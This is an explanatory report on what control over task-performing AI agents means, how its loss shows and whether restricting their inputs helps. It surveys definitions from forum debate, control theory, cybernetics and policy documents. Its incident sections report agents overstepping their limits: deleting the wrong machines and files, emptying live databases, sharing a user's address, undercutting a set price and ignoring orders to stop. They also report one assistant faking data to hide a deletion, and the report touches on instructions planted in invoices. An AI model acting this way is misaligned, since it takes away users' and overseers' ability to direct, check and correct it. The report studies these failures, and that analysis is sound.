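# Keeping task-performing AI systems under control: what control means, how its loss shows, and whether limiting inputs helps

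## The question and the systems it concerns

Controlling a task-performing AI system means making sure that it does its particular job and little else, and that people can still direct, correct and stop it while it works. These systems do bounded work at roughly the level of a competent person. Examples include a robot that sorts parcels, a program that writes and tests code, and an automated clerk that checks invoices. Much of the writing on AI risk instead concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that could do more or less any intellectual work a human can, or superintelligence, which would go well beyond that.

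The questions about AI systems that perform tasks are more practical. What does it mean to have such a system under control? How would its operator, the person or organisation that sets the task and is responsible for the result, notice a loss of control? Would it help to restrict what the system learns, reads and encounters?

The questions in this report came up in a short exchange in September 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The forum was hosting a reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, opened the first session, on the history of economic growth and of AI. A commenter, SteveG, argued that a machine could lack many human abilities and still be extremely dangerous, and KatjaGrace asked which characteristics would make it so. Another commenter,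 rlsj, replied that an AI can be dangerous only if it escapes human control, and asked whether anyone needs to take that risk. rlsj thought that autonomous labourers, assembly-line workers, clerks and low-level managers would probably be enough for a society of abundance, and that building them would not require risking a loss of control.

KatjaGrace asked in what sense such a labourer is under control, and how one would tell if it had escaped. The answer was that its behaviour would show it, by "doing something you neither ordered nor wanted". rlsj then considered a human labourer with an IQ of about 90, and thought the only likely way to lose control of him was for an agitator to put contrary ideas into his head. With a machine, one could simply keep the agitator out, and rlsj did not find "censorship for robots" such a horrible regime.

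That is a lot of theory for a forum comment. It contains four claims, and each could be right while the others are wrong.

1. A worker is out of control when it does something that its operator neither ordered nor wanted. (Yet another commenter, leplen, objected at once that a system can get out of control while doing exactly what someone told it to do.)
2. The operator can tell. Loss of control shows in behaviour, so somebody who watches the behaviour will see it.
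3. Trouble comes from an agitator. The wording was "only likely way", so a freak exception would not refute the claim, but a second common cause would. The case for censorship hangs on this: if bad ideas have to reach the worker from outside, then whoever controls what reaches the worker controls the trouble.
4. Workers of modest ability are enough. They would deliver the material benefits that people want from AI, and so nobody needs to build anything harder to control.

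rlsj questioned the claim that modest workers are enough, asking "But can they operate without a working AGI?" The proposed way to find out was to let the robots stumble onward. One anonymous reply guessed that they probably could, since most low-level jobs don't use much of a person's general intelligence. rlsj also wrote that programming is easy wherever people thoroughly understand the task, and that the rewarding approach to everything else is to break it down into identifiable subtasks. An automated clerk built this way would be a collection of well-understood routines. That was a reasonable guess in 2014, but most of the automated clerks that firms run today work differently, and the difference matters for all four claims.

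### Five systems on three scales

People call a machine "narrow" for several different reasons. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, offers a way to separate them. It describes full AGI as the combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person's input or oversight. Generality is the breadth of its scope and its ability to adapt to new tasks. Intelligence is its competence at whatever cognitive tasks it performs.

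A system can score high on one scale and low on the others. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but very narrow. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but is neither general nor especially clever. Aguirre thinks the acute dangers come from systems that score high on all three properties. He considers systems that lack one of them easier to manage, and systems that lack two easier still.

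The table applies his scales to five systems. Aguirre discusses chess programs and self-driving cars himself; the other placements follow from his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low: it returns a move when someone gives it a position | Very low: one game | Far above human |
| Warehouse sorting robot | Moderate: it works a shift with nobody approving each pick | Low: parcels of many shapes, one kind of job | Around human level or below |
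| Driverless taxi | High: nobody sits at the wheel | Low as a job, wider in the knowledge it needs | Around human level |
| General language model, employed as an invoice clerk | As much as the operator allows | High in the model, low in the job | Around human level, sometimes above |
| The same model, free to choose its tasks | High | High | Same as the clerk |

The chess engine shows why narrow systems appeal to people worried about control. It will play moves that no human could have predicted, since a human who could predict them could beat it, but it will only play chess. Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI whose scope and behaviour people can predict, even if they cannot predict its results. The scope, behaviour and results of a general-purpose system can all surprise its makers. For a chess engine, rlsj's test is nearly trivial, because the worst it can do on the board is lose, and everyone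 can see that.

The driverless taxi is a harder case. Driving is a single job and seems narrow, but Aguirre remarks that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world before it can drive reliably enough for such a safety-critical task. A ball rolling into the street, for example, means something different from a plastic bag. This again raises rlsj's open question of whether a narrow job needs a fairly broad machine to do it well.

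The two bottom rows of the table, the invoice clerk and the system that picks its own tasks, contain the same model. They differ only in the instructions people gave the model and what they connected it to. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and he suspects it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous one.

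### Two ways of being narrow

A system is narrow by construction if it can do only one kind of task because of how its developers built or trained it. It is narrow by assignment if it can do many kinds of task but its operator uses it for only one.

One quick way to tell whether a system is narrow or general is to ask what it would take to give it a different job. Aguirre describes narrow AI as needing retraining for new tasks, so turning a chess engine into an invoice clerk means starting almost from scratch. A general system that already processes invoices can become a travel agent if someone rewrites a paragraph of instructions and connects some different software. By this test, language models are general, although some people call them narrow because they learn only to predict the next piece of text in the first stage of their training. Aguirre finds that label misleading, because predicting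 text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting system is surprisingly general.

On this view, rlsj's human labourer is narrow only in the job he is assigned. The man on the assembly line can also cook, argue, read a pamphlet and organise a strike. The worry about contrary ideas only makes sense for a worker who can do more than the job requires, so it doesn't apply to a chess engine.

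The best evidence on how firms build these systems comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It concentrates on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. In 70% of cases the developers relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model (giving it written instructions) and did not change its weights, the numbers that training sets. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed commercial models, and 10 named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models. One exception was a team that had fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further, for infrastructure maintenance, to save money at high volume. Engineers tried the most powerful models they could get and kept what worked, and nobody seems to have picked a general model for the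 sake of generality. The running costs were negligible next to the wages of the experts whose time the systems were saving.

The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and towards the Americas, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed rates. But a separate count supports the same conclusion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products and found that nearly all of them depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Thirteen of the 30 are platforms for automating business workflows, which closely resemble clerical work. The index left out products built for a single domain, so we can't tell from it how many specialised systems are in use elsewhere, but it does show that the leading products for office automation run on general models.

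Most of today's AI systems for office work are probably narrow only because of the tasks they are assigned. A model that processes invoices could also write a sonnet or debug a web server. Its operator relies on it to stick to invoices, and on whatever safeguards are in place to stop it if it doesn't.

### How an agent does its job

The usual word for such a worker is "agent", meaning an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, through software tools or through a body. Definitions vary widely. Staufer and colleagues counted a product as an agent only if it worked with little oversight, broke a high-level goal into steps, changed things in its environment and coped with vague instructions. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls in a row without help and being able to write to a computer, not just read from it. They add that words like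 "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation when applied to agents and don't imply human-like intention. The same caution applies throughout this report.

Suppose a firm sets up the invoice clerk. The operator writes an instruction in ordinary English: match each incoming invoice to a purchase order, schedule payment if the two agree, and pass the invoice to an employee if they don't. The operator also connects four tools, small programs that the model can call. One reads the mailbox, one searches the order database, one writes to the payment ledger, and one sends messages to staff.

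Then a loop starts. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, gives the model the instruction and the list of tools. The model produces text requesting the mailbox tool. The scaffolding runs that tool and adds the result, an invoice for forty chairs, to the text the model is working from. The model runs again on the longer text and requests a search for the matching order, which turns out to be for thirty-six chairs. The model runs once more and writes a note to a member of staff, which the scaffolding sends. The whole sequence of actions is the agent's trajectory. It includes three tool calls, the minimum set by Staufer and colleagues.

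The operator's instruction is text that makes some outputs much more likely than others. The effect is strong in a good model, but the instruction isn't binding. The agent's permissions are the accounts, passwords and access rights that other software enforces no matter what the model produces. Unlike a chess engine, an agent can easily have access to more than its job requires. For example, the clerk's ledger account might also allow changes to last year's entries, simply because the firm's accounts are set up that way by default. The agent could then alter those entries even though the operator never mentioned them.

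The loop has another consequence. Everything the agent reads ends up in the same stream of text as the operator's instruction, and that includes an invoice written by a stranger. If rlsj's agitator has a modern form, this is the obvious way in. (NxGenSentience, another commenter in the 2014 thread, wanted to seal robots off from radio and networks altogether, which would be hard on a clerk whose work arrives by email.)

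It also makes the agent difficult to check beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes this to the design. Developers build agents to be flexible across uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance. For example, an agent with four tools that makes ten calls can make them in 4¹⁰ different sequences, a little over a million, before counting what it writes in each call. Most of those sequences make no sense and will never occur, but a tester would have to know which ones.

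Longer tasks are also less reliable. Aguirre calculates that if each step goes right 97% of the time and one bad step spoils the result, a 10-step task succeeds about 74% of the time and a 20-step task only about 54% (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never catches its own mistakes, so it is too pessimistic for a system that checks its work, and the figures change with better models. Still, it helps explain what practitioners were doing in 2025. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was developers' biggest problem, that 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and that teams knowingly gave up some capability in exchange for control. Much of the control in these deployments came from short runs and human intervention, and little came from limiting what the model could do.

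IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives some idea of how common such workers are. It reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which collected 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June 2026. Twelve per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing came last, at 3%. The survey covered AI agents, so it presumably left out the conventional robots that have welded car bodies for decades. Even so, of the workers on rlsj's list, clerks are well ahead of assembly-line hands among AI agents, and these clerks are general models given a job description.

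## What it means to have a working system under control

rlsj's definition in the 2014 exchange was that a worker is out of control when its behaviour is neither ordered nor wanted. Applying it means asking two yes-or-no questions about anything the worker does. Did the operator order it? Did the operator want it? The answers give four cases. The table shows them for the invoice clerk.

| | Wanted | Not wanted |
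|---|---|---|
| Ordered | It pays an invoice that matches its order | It refuses to pay because the order says "thirty-six chairs" and the invoice says "36 chairs" |
| Not ordered | It tells staff that a supplier has billed them twice | It changes last year's ledger entries |

Under the definition, only the changed ledger entries count as a loss of control. When leplen objected that an obedient system can also be out of control, rlsj couldn't see how following orders was relevant and repeated the definition. leplen then partly conceded, agreeing that a system that does something neither ordered nor wanted is definitely out of control. The bottom right box is a sufficient sign of lost control but not a necessary one, as the other boxes show.

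### Ordered but not wanted

leplen's example was the "outcome pump" from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The pump is an imaginary machine that brings about a chosen outcome by resetting time whenever anything else happens. If you ask it for heads and toss a coin, you will only ever see heads. Now suppose your elderly mother is stuck in a burning building. You are in a hurry, so you show the pump her photograph and ask it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body a long way.

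The pump did what you ordered. It has no ill will and doesn't understand the request. It keeps whichever future scores well on the measure you gave it, and many terrible futures score well. You could add that she must come out alive, but Yudkowsky argues that such repairs always allow some other terrible outcome, because what you want depends on far more values than you would think to list.

The pump also has an emergency button for the user to press if he regrets the outcome. Every order automatically includes a heavy penalty for futures in which he presses it. This safeguard fails when he wants to press the button but can't, because the penalty doesn't apply. In the essay, a burning beam falls on him before he can reach it.

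An invoice clerk is much less dangerous than this. Yudkowsky divides wish-granting genies into those you can trust to do what you should have wished for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The clerk is like the third kind, since it can't search through all possible futures for one that fits the wording. It can still produce a stupid result by following the wording, as with the chairs.

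In a work-to-rule protest, employees deliberately obstruct their employer by obeying every regulation to the letter. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes Parisian taxi drivers who, when they had a quarrel with the authorities, would all follow the traffic code exactly and bring the city's traffic to a halt. No driver disobeyed anything, so under rlsj's definition none of them was out of control. But the authorities couldn't get what they wanted from the taxis, because they had been relying on the drivers' judgement to fill the gaps in the rules, and the drivers could withhold it. An automated worker that lacks this judgement can produce the same result without any grievance.

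### Initiative and luck

The clerk that reports a double bill has done something useful without being ordered to. rlsj's definition rightly doesn't count this as a loss of control, because a worker who needed an order for every useful act would be of little use. But the operator finds out whether such an act is welcome only after the clerk has done it, and the same tendency can also lead to unwelcome acts.

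OpenAI described this kind of tendency in the system card, or published testing report, for its coding model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the card warned that the model was inclined to treat actions as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden them. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) retells an example from the card in which a user told the model to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, ended the processes running on them and deleted working files. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that some unsaved work on one machine might be lost. The same behaviour would have looked resourceful if the user had meant machines 5, 6 and 7.

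Luck is a harder problem for the definition. Suppose a faulty clerk pays every invoice without checking it. In a month when all the invoices happen to be correct, it makes exactly the payments that the operator ordered and wanted. Anyone who judged it by its actions would put the whole month in the top left box. But the clerk would have paid a bad invoice too if one had arrived. Control therefore has to cover conditions that might arise in the job as well as the ones that did. A tester can check some of them, for instance by slipping a false invoice into the pile.

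The bottom right box also proves less than it may seem to. A sorting robot that drops a parcel has done something that nobody ordered or wanted, but no one would evacuate the warehouse. The operator's control failed over that parcel at that moment, and it may be sound everywhere else. (Official definitions usually keep the phrase "loss of control" for graver failures.)

### Two agents that had permission

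In practice it is often unclear what the operator ordered, or even what he wanted. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The agent arranged a pickup between 8 and 10 in the evening, the buyer arrived at about 9:15, and at 9:27 he received an automated message from Robb's account that read "Yep, I'm here!" Nobody came to the door, so the buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad rating.

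Robb at first said he had approved none of this, then went through the records with Meta's staff. Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* recounts that he had authorised automatic messages to buyers when he set up the agent, choosing "Allow Always" when Muse offered him one-time or permanent permission. The message template included a pickup address he had typed in himself. But he had expected the agent to ask him before it accepted an offer. According to Mint, Meta maintained that nothing had breached its privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

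Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like handing someone your keys and a to-do list. The keys are the agent's permissions and the list is its instructions. Robb's instructions included the sale and his permissions gave the agent access to the messaging system, but neither conveyed his full intent, which included being asked first.

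The other case is from July 2026, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* summarises it from the account of the software engineer Bruno Lemos. He asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol for seed data, which is made-up records for trying out an application on one's own machine. The agent ran the application's tests and then began the usual cleanup. According to the fuller entry in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, the project's settings listed the live database's address as the test address, so the cleanup emptied the live database.

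This account comes from Lemos himself. OpenAI has acknowledged unauthorised deletions, but the published summaries don't include an explanation of his. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* quotes the company as saying that "the model makes an honest mistake", but that remark described a different fault, in which agents with full access wiped users' home folders. Two weeks after Lemos's loss, another developer reported a database loss involving another company's model, saying that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reset a live database during a repair because it used the live address instead of a disposable one. The reset deleted all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

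The answer to rlsj's second question, whether Lemos wanted what the agent did, depends on how the action is described. Lemos presumably had no objection to the agent cleaning up after the tests, but he certainly objected to it emptying the live database, and these were the same action. Philosophers have known since Elizabeth Anscombe's work in the 1950s that a person can intend an action under one description and not under another. A definition of control that depends on what the operator wanted has the same problem.

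The word "ordered" is also a problem, because "not ordered" covers actions that the operator allowed, actions that nobody mentioned and actions that the operator forbade. Robb had allowed the messages. Lemos, as far as his account shows, had said nothing about the live database. The clearest example of a forbidden action is from 2025. The coding assistant of a company called Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to change any code, and then made up data to cover the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written summary that doesn't represent the OECD's official view. Muse made a milder error of this kind when it suggested that Robb would take $100 less for another item than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error but never called the shared address one, presumably because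 Robb's permission covered it.

One repair is to ask what a reasonable operator would have wanted. Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, reports that the third level of OpenAI's misbehaviour scale covers conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. By that standard, the emptied database is easy to classify, and the shared address probably is too. The standard is good for judging an act afterwards, but an operator can't use it to determine whether the system would have stopped at the next such act.

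### Four types of control by interpretation

One set of rival definitions of control concerns how much a system should read into an order. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control in 2020, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates the four types and renames one to avoid a clash of terms.

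- Explicit control: the system follows direct orders. The car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway.
- Implicit control: the system applies basic common sense to the order. The car stops on the hard shoulder.
- Intention-based control (Yampolskiy called it "aligned"): the system models what the person is after and does what the person probably wants. The car drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet.
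- Delegated control: the system acts on what it calculates that people would approve of, without waiting for an order. The car takes the passenger to a gym.

Explicit control fails for the reasons that the outcome pump illustrates. Yampolskiy adds the logical objection that no system can follow every possible order. If you order a system to disobey you, obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it. This is true, but few operators will need to give that order. The practical problem with explicit control is that obeying orders literally is unsafe in situations such as driving on a motorway.

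At the opposite end, delegated control is hardly control at all, because the person has stopped giving orders. Uuk and colleagues therefore place useful control in the middle of the range. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They accept that giving a system more freedom to interpret orders leads to fewer disasters from bad or badly worded orders, but leaves people with less command over what it will do.

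The definition is too strict in requiring prediction, because the owner of a chess engine controls it well enough without predicting its moves. Intention-based control also depends heavily on the system's guess about what someone wants. The operator can see that guess only in the resulting action, unless the system asks first, as Robb expected it to.

Uuk and colleagues distinguish control from alignment, which means pursuing the objectives that someone intends. In their view, a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but control doesn't require alignment, since enough safety measures might contain a system with the wrong objectives.

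### Control as getting what you set out to get

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control very differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to reliably achieve them, rather than as control over a machine. They object that much of the literature on losing control never defines control. In their terms, a goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. The entity is the person or group that sets the goal, and the system is whatever the entity uses to reach it.

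The wording rules out success by luck. A goal that would come about anyway doesn't count, and neither does one reached once by accident, because that isn't reliable. Chin and colleagues then give four requirements, each of which can fail differently.

1. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them. A board that can't agree on anything has failed here, and so has a manager who can't abandon a target that no longer makes sense.
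2. The system needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensors may lag or distort, decisions may stall, and an intervention may come at the wrong time or in the wrong place.
3. The system needs requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way. It may lack force, reaction time or reach.
4. The parts of the system must have goals that fit the higher-level goals and one another. Two departments that each meet their targets by dumping work on the other fail this one.

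Chin and colleagues also hold that control exists at different levels and always belongs to someone in particular. This helps explain the case of the emptied database. The agent may well have produced the test data Lemos requested, but he also had a higher-level goal, which was an application with its live data intact, and the agent's work on the request defeated that goal. Likewise, a sale that Meta's permission system allowed was not fine for the person whose address was sent out.

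The definition can't show whether an operator controls a given machine. Chin and colleagues say their framework doesn't require people to have control over AI systems, only over the things they care about. A firm with an unruly clerk might still count as in control if a generous insurer and a second clerk on standby ensured that its bills were reliably paid. Another firm might have a perfectly obedient clerk and not count, because its customers have gone bankrupt and it misses every target. Control over outcomes may be the better thing to measure for humanity's prospects, but somebody deciding whether to leave a robot running overnight needs to know whether they can control the robot.

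### What control theory can prove

Around 1960, Rudolf Kalman introduced precise engineering definitions of the two abilities that rlsj took for granted, getting a system to do something and telling what it's doing. A system is controllable if inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows its inputs and outputs over a finite time can work out the state it started in.

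Take a cart on a straight track. Its state consists of its position p and its speed v. Each second its position changes by v, and its speed changes by whatever push u the operator gives it:

new p = p + v
new v = v + u

Suppose the cart is at rest at zero and the operator wants to move it to 10 metres and stop it there. A push of 10 sets the speed to 10 while the position is still zero. In the next second the cart moves to 10 metres, and a push of −10 brings the speed back to zero. Two suitable pushes can bring the cart to any combination of position and speed, so it is controllable.

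Whether the cart is observable depends on the instruments. An operator with a position sensor can work out the whole state, because two position readings a second apart give the speed. With only a speedometer, the operator can still steer the cart but can never work out where it is, because the readings are the same whether it started at zero or a kilometre down the track.

Any system whose equations have this linear form can be tested with matrices. Suppose the state x is a list of n numbers, its next value is Ax + Bu, where u is the input, and the output is Cx. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that inputs can move the state in all n independent directions. It's observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

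None of this carries over neatly to a clerk that runs on a language model. Nobody has a short list of numbers that describes its state, or equations that predict the effect of the next instruction. Controllability also means only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists, and the operator still has to find it. It is also too strict a requirement, because an employer doesn't need to be able to bring an invoice clerk into every possible state. Chin and colleagues object to engineering definitions because a school teacher can be in control of a class without any such equations. Still, the speedometer case shows that directing a system and seeing what it does are separate abilities, and an operator can have either one without the other.

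### Reasons, responsibility and employment

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose main concern was responsibility, published an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Their account sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

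The conditions identify fairly well what went wrong with the keyboard sale. Muse confirmed that Robb was at home although he wasn't available to meet anyone, so the message didn't track the most relevant fact. Tracing was also a problem, because Robb gave the permission but misunderstood what it covered, while Meta understood the permission but knew nothing about this sale.

Tracking is difficult to measure because it needs an agreed list of the reasons that matter, and people who deploy a system together may disagree about them. Tracing can succeed even when nobody is able to intervene. For example, an engineer may fully understand a machine and accept responsibility for it, but be asleep when it goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately allow for control without a person operating the system directly, which is sensible for an airbag but less reassuring for an AI system that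 does clerical work and has access to a bank account.

Courts dealt with wayward workers long before software agents existed. In the United States, an employer must generally pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes while acting within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law, an employee acts within that scope when he is performing assigned work or engaging in conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside it when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who takes a bad short cut is normally still within the scope of employment, but one who abandons his round and drives to the coast for the weekend is not.

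An AI agent isn't legally an employee, but the comparison is useful. The sale was Robb's business and the cleanup was part of Lemos's job, so a human assistant who did either would probably have stayed within the scope of employment. Even a forbidden act can fall within that scope. This is reasonable for a rule that decides who pays, but it makes the rule a poor test of control, because an employer may have to pay for an act he had no way to prevent. The rule also depends on what the employee intended. Courts can infer a van driver's intent, but intent has no settled meaning for a language model. And because the rule refers to conduct "subject to the employer's control", using it to define control would be circular.

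### How much trouble one supervisor can handle

Chin and colleagues' requirement of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby proved a limit on what any regulator can do. "Variety" here means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose that 16 kinds of disturbance can affect a piece of work and the supervisor has 4 responses. Ashby assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. With only 4 responses for 16 disturbances, the supervisor must use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, and these lead to at least 4 different outcomes. No choice of responses can therefore reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. Holding the work to a single outcome requires at least 16 responses.

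A billing example reaches this limit. Errors add a whole number of dollars, from 0 to 15, to a bill, and the supervisor can take off only 0, 4, 8 or 12. The best policy is to take off the largest amount that doesn't exceed the error. Customers still overpay by 0, 1, 2 or 3 dollars, and no other policy leaves fewer than these four outcomes.

With ten workers, each of whom can meet any of the 16 disturbances at the same moment, the supervisor faces 16¹⁰ joint situations, about 1.1 trillion. If the supervisor can answer each worker separately, there are 4¹⁰ joint responses, roughly a million, and each worker still has at least 4 possible outcomes. If the supervisor can only send one reply to all ten, there are at least 16¹⁰/4 joint outcomes, about 275 billion. Most of these would be minor variations, but the calculation counts every difference equally, however little it matters.

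In practice a supervisor is likely to run out of time first, and Chin and colleagues count the frequency of intervention as part of variety. Suppose each worker asks a question every ten minutes and each answer takes two minutes. One worker then takes up 12 minutes of every hour, and five take up all of the supervisor's time. Twenty workers would need 240 minutes of answers every hour, so either three quarters of their questions go unanswered or the supervisor starts approving without reading.

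An employer can deal with this limit by reducing the disturbances, as a factory does when it standardises parts. Short runs also help, which may be one reason Pan and colleagues found that most deployed agents stop for a human within ten steps. The employer can also add responses by hiring more supervisors or handing some of the supervision to other software, although someone then has to supervise that software. A stop button helps the supervisor in a different way, because it produces the same outcome, halted work, for many different disturbances, and so is an exception to Ashby's assumption. It's crude, but one person can use it to control a thousand workers if the halt comes before the damage.

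### A definition with three parts

For someone who employs a task-performing system, the usable pieces of these definitions fit together as follows. An operator has a system under control, for a particular job, to the extent that the operator can do three things:

1. Direct it. The operator's instructions, read with ordinary good sense, reliably determine what the system does across the conditions that the job may present.
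2. See what it does. The operator can find out what the system is doing or has done, soon enough to act on it and without relying only on the system's own account.
3. Correct or stop it. The operator can change the system's course or halt it, and the change takes effect in time to matter.

Control in this sense comes in degrees and belongs to a particular operator. The operator doesn't have to predict each action, and the system can still take initiative. An operator with excellent control can still get bad results by giving terrible instructions. The table applies the three parts to the cases so far.

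| Case | Direct | See | Correct or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome pump | By the letter only | Once the outcome has happened | No: the user can't reach the button |
| Work-to-rule protest | By the letter only | Yes | Slowly, by changing the rules or settling the dispute |
| Clerk that reports a double bill | Yes, if it would also leave the matter alone when told to | Yes, from its message | Yes |
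| Lucky clerk | No | Only if somebody tests it | Yes, once somebody has noticed |
| Muse and the keyboard | Partly | Too late | For later sales only |
| Emptied database | Partly | After the deletion | The agent, but not the deletion |

Muse fell short on all three. It went below a price that Robb had set, so his instructions didn't reliably steer it. He found out late at night, after the agent had already sent the buyer an apology in his name. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that he then corrected it in words. That only added another instruction. Later he disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which is a much firmer correction because it removes permissions. The buyer already had the address, and neither step could change that.

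A system can also keep data it took in before it was disconnected. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has seen. The AI Incident Database lists a complaint that an assistant called Instinct summarised a user's stored emails after she had cut off its access to her account.

An agent's speed further limits the third part. In September 2026 a user reported that a coding agent had deleted about 48,218 files in 103 seconds while repairing what should have been isolated copies of his software. Nobody has independently verified the account. If it's right, a person who noticed after ten seconds would, at the average rate, already have lost almost 5,000 files. Stop commands may also not work at all. The database has one report of an agent that kept trying to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at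 Meta, despite her orders to stop.

Lemos was luckier than most of these people. The agent couldn't restore his database, 鹭羽 writes, but he had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. The backup limited the loss to an hour's data, though it didn't help him direct the agent or see what it was doing. A separate test database would have protected him better, and so would the security rule of least privilege, which would have denied the agent access to the live one. The model could have been the same in all three arrangements, so whether Lemos had it under control depended a good deal on what it could access and whether he could undo its actions.

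## When a failure counts as a loss of control

People use the phrase "loss of control" for an agent that empties one developer's database, and also for machines that end human civilisation. Four different things can go wrong with a worker such as the invoice clerk:

- Error: the clerk does its assigned task but gets it wrong. It reads 36 chairs as 86 and pays too much.
- Deviation: the clerk does something outside its task or against its instructions, such as changing last year's ledger entries.
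- Misuse: a person directs the clerk to do harm. A dishonest employee has it pay invoices from a company that his brother owns.
- Loss of control: the operator can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the clerk.

A failure can start as an error, a deviation or misuse, and it counts as a loss of control if the operator cannot end it. If an accountant catches the misread invoice that afternoon, it was only an error. If the clerk repeats the mistake on ten thousand invoices and nobody knows how to stop it, the operator has also lost control. Misuse differs in that the dishonest employee may have the clerk under excellent control. If a stranger plants instructions in an invoice and the clerk follows them, control passes from the operator to the stranger.

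### Two official definitions

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the full wording, which adds possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes of goal. The definition leaves out the operator's ability to see what the system is doing. The Code's safety chapter also seems to place no duties on a firm that only uses an AI invoice clerk, since the European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

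The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 review of the scientific evidence, defines loss of control much more narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this left it unclear whether a failure would count if recovery was very difficult but possible. Under the 2026 wording, such a failure counts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older phrase.

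The table applies both definitions to some real and imaginary failures.

| Failure | Code of Practice, read literally | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk misreads one invoice | No | No |
| Replit's coding assistant deletes a live database against orders | Yes: nobody could reliably direct it | No: people could easily regain control |
| An embezzler uses the clerk to pay his brother | No: people can still direct it | No: it is under somebody's control |
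| An agent locks administrators out of the computers that run hospitals and ports, until they pull the machines offline | Yes | Yes, if the recovery is extremely costly |
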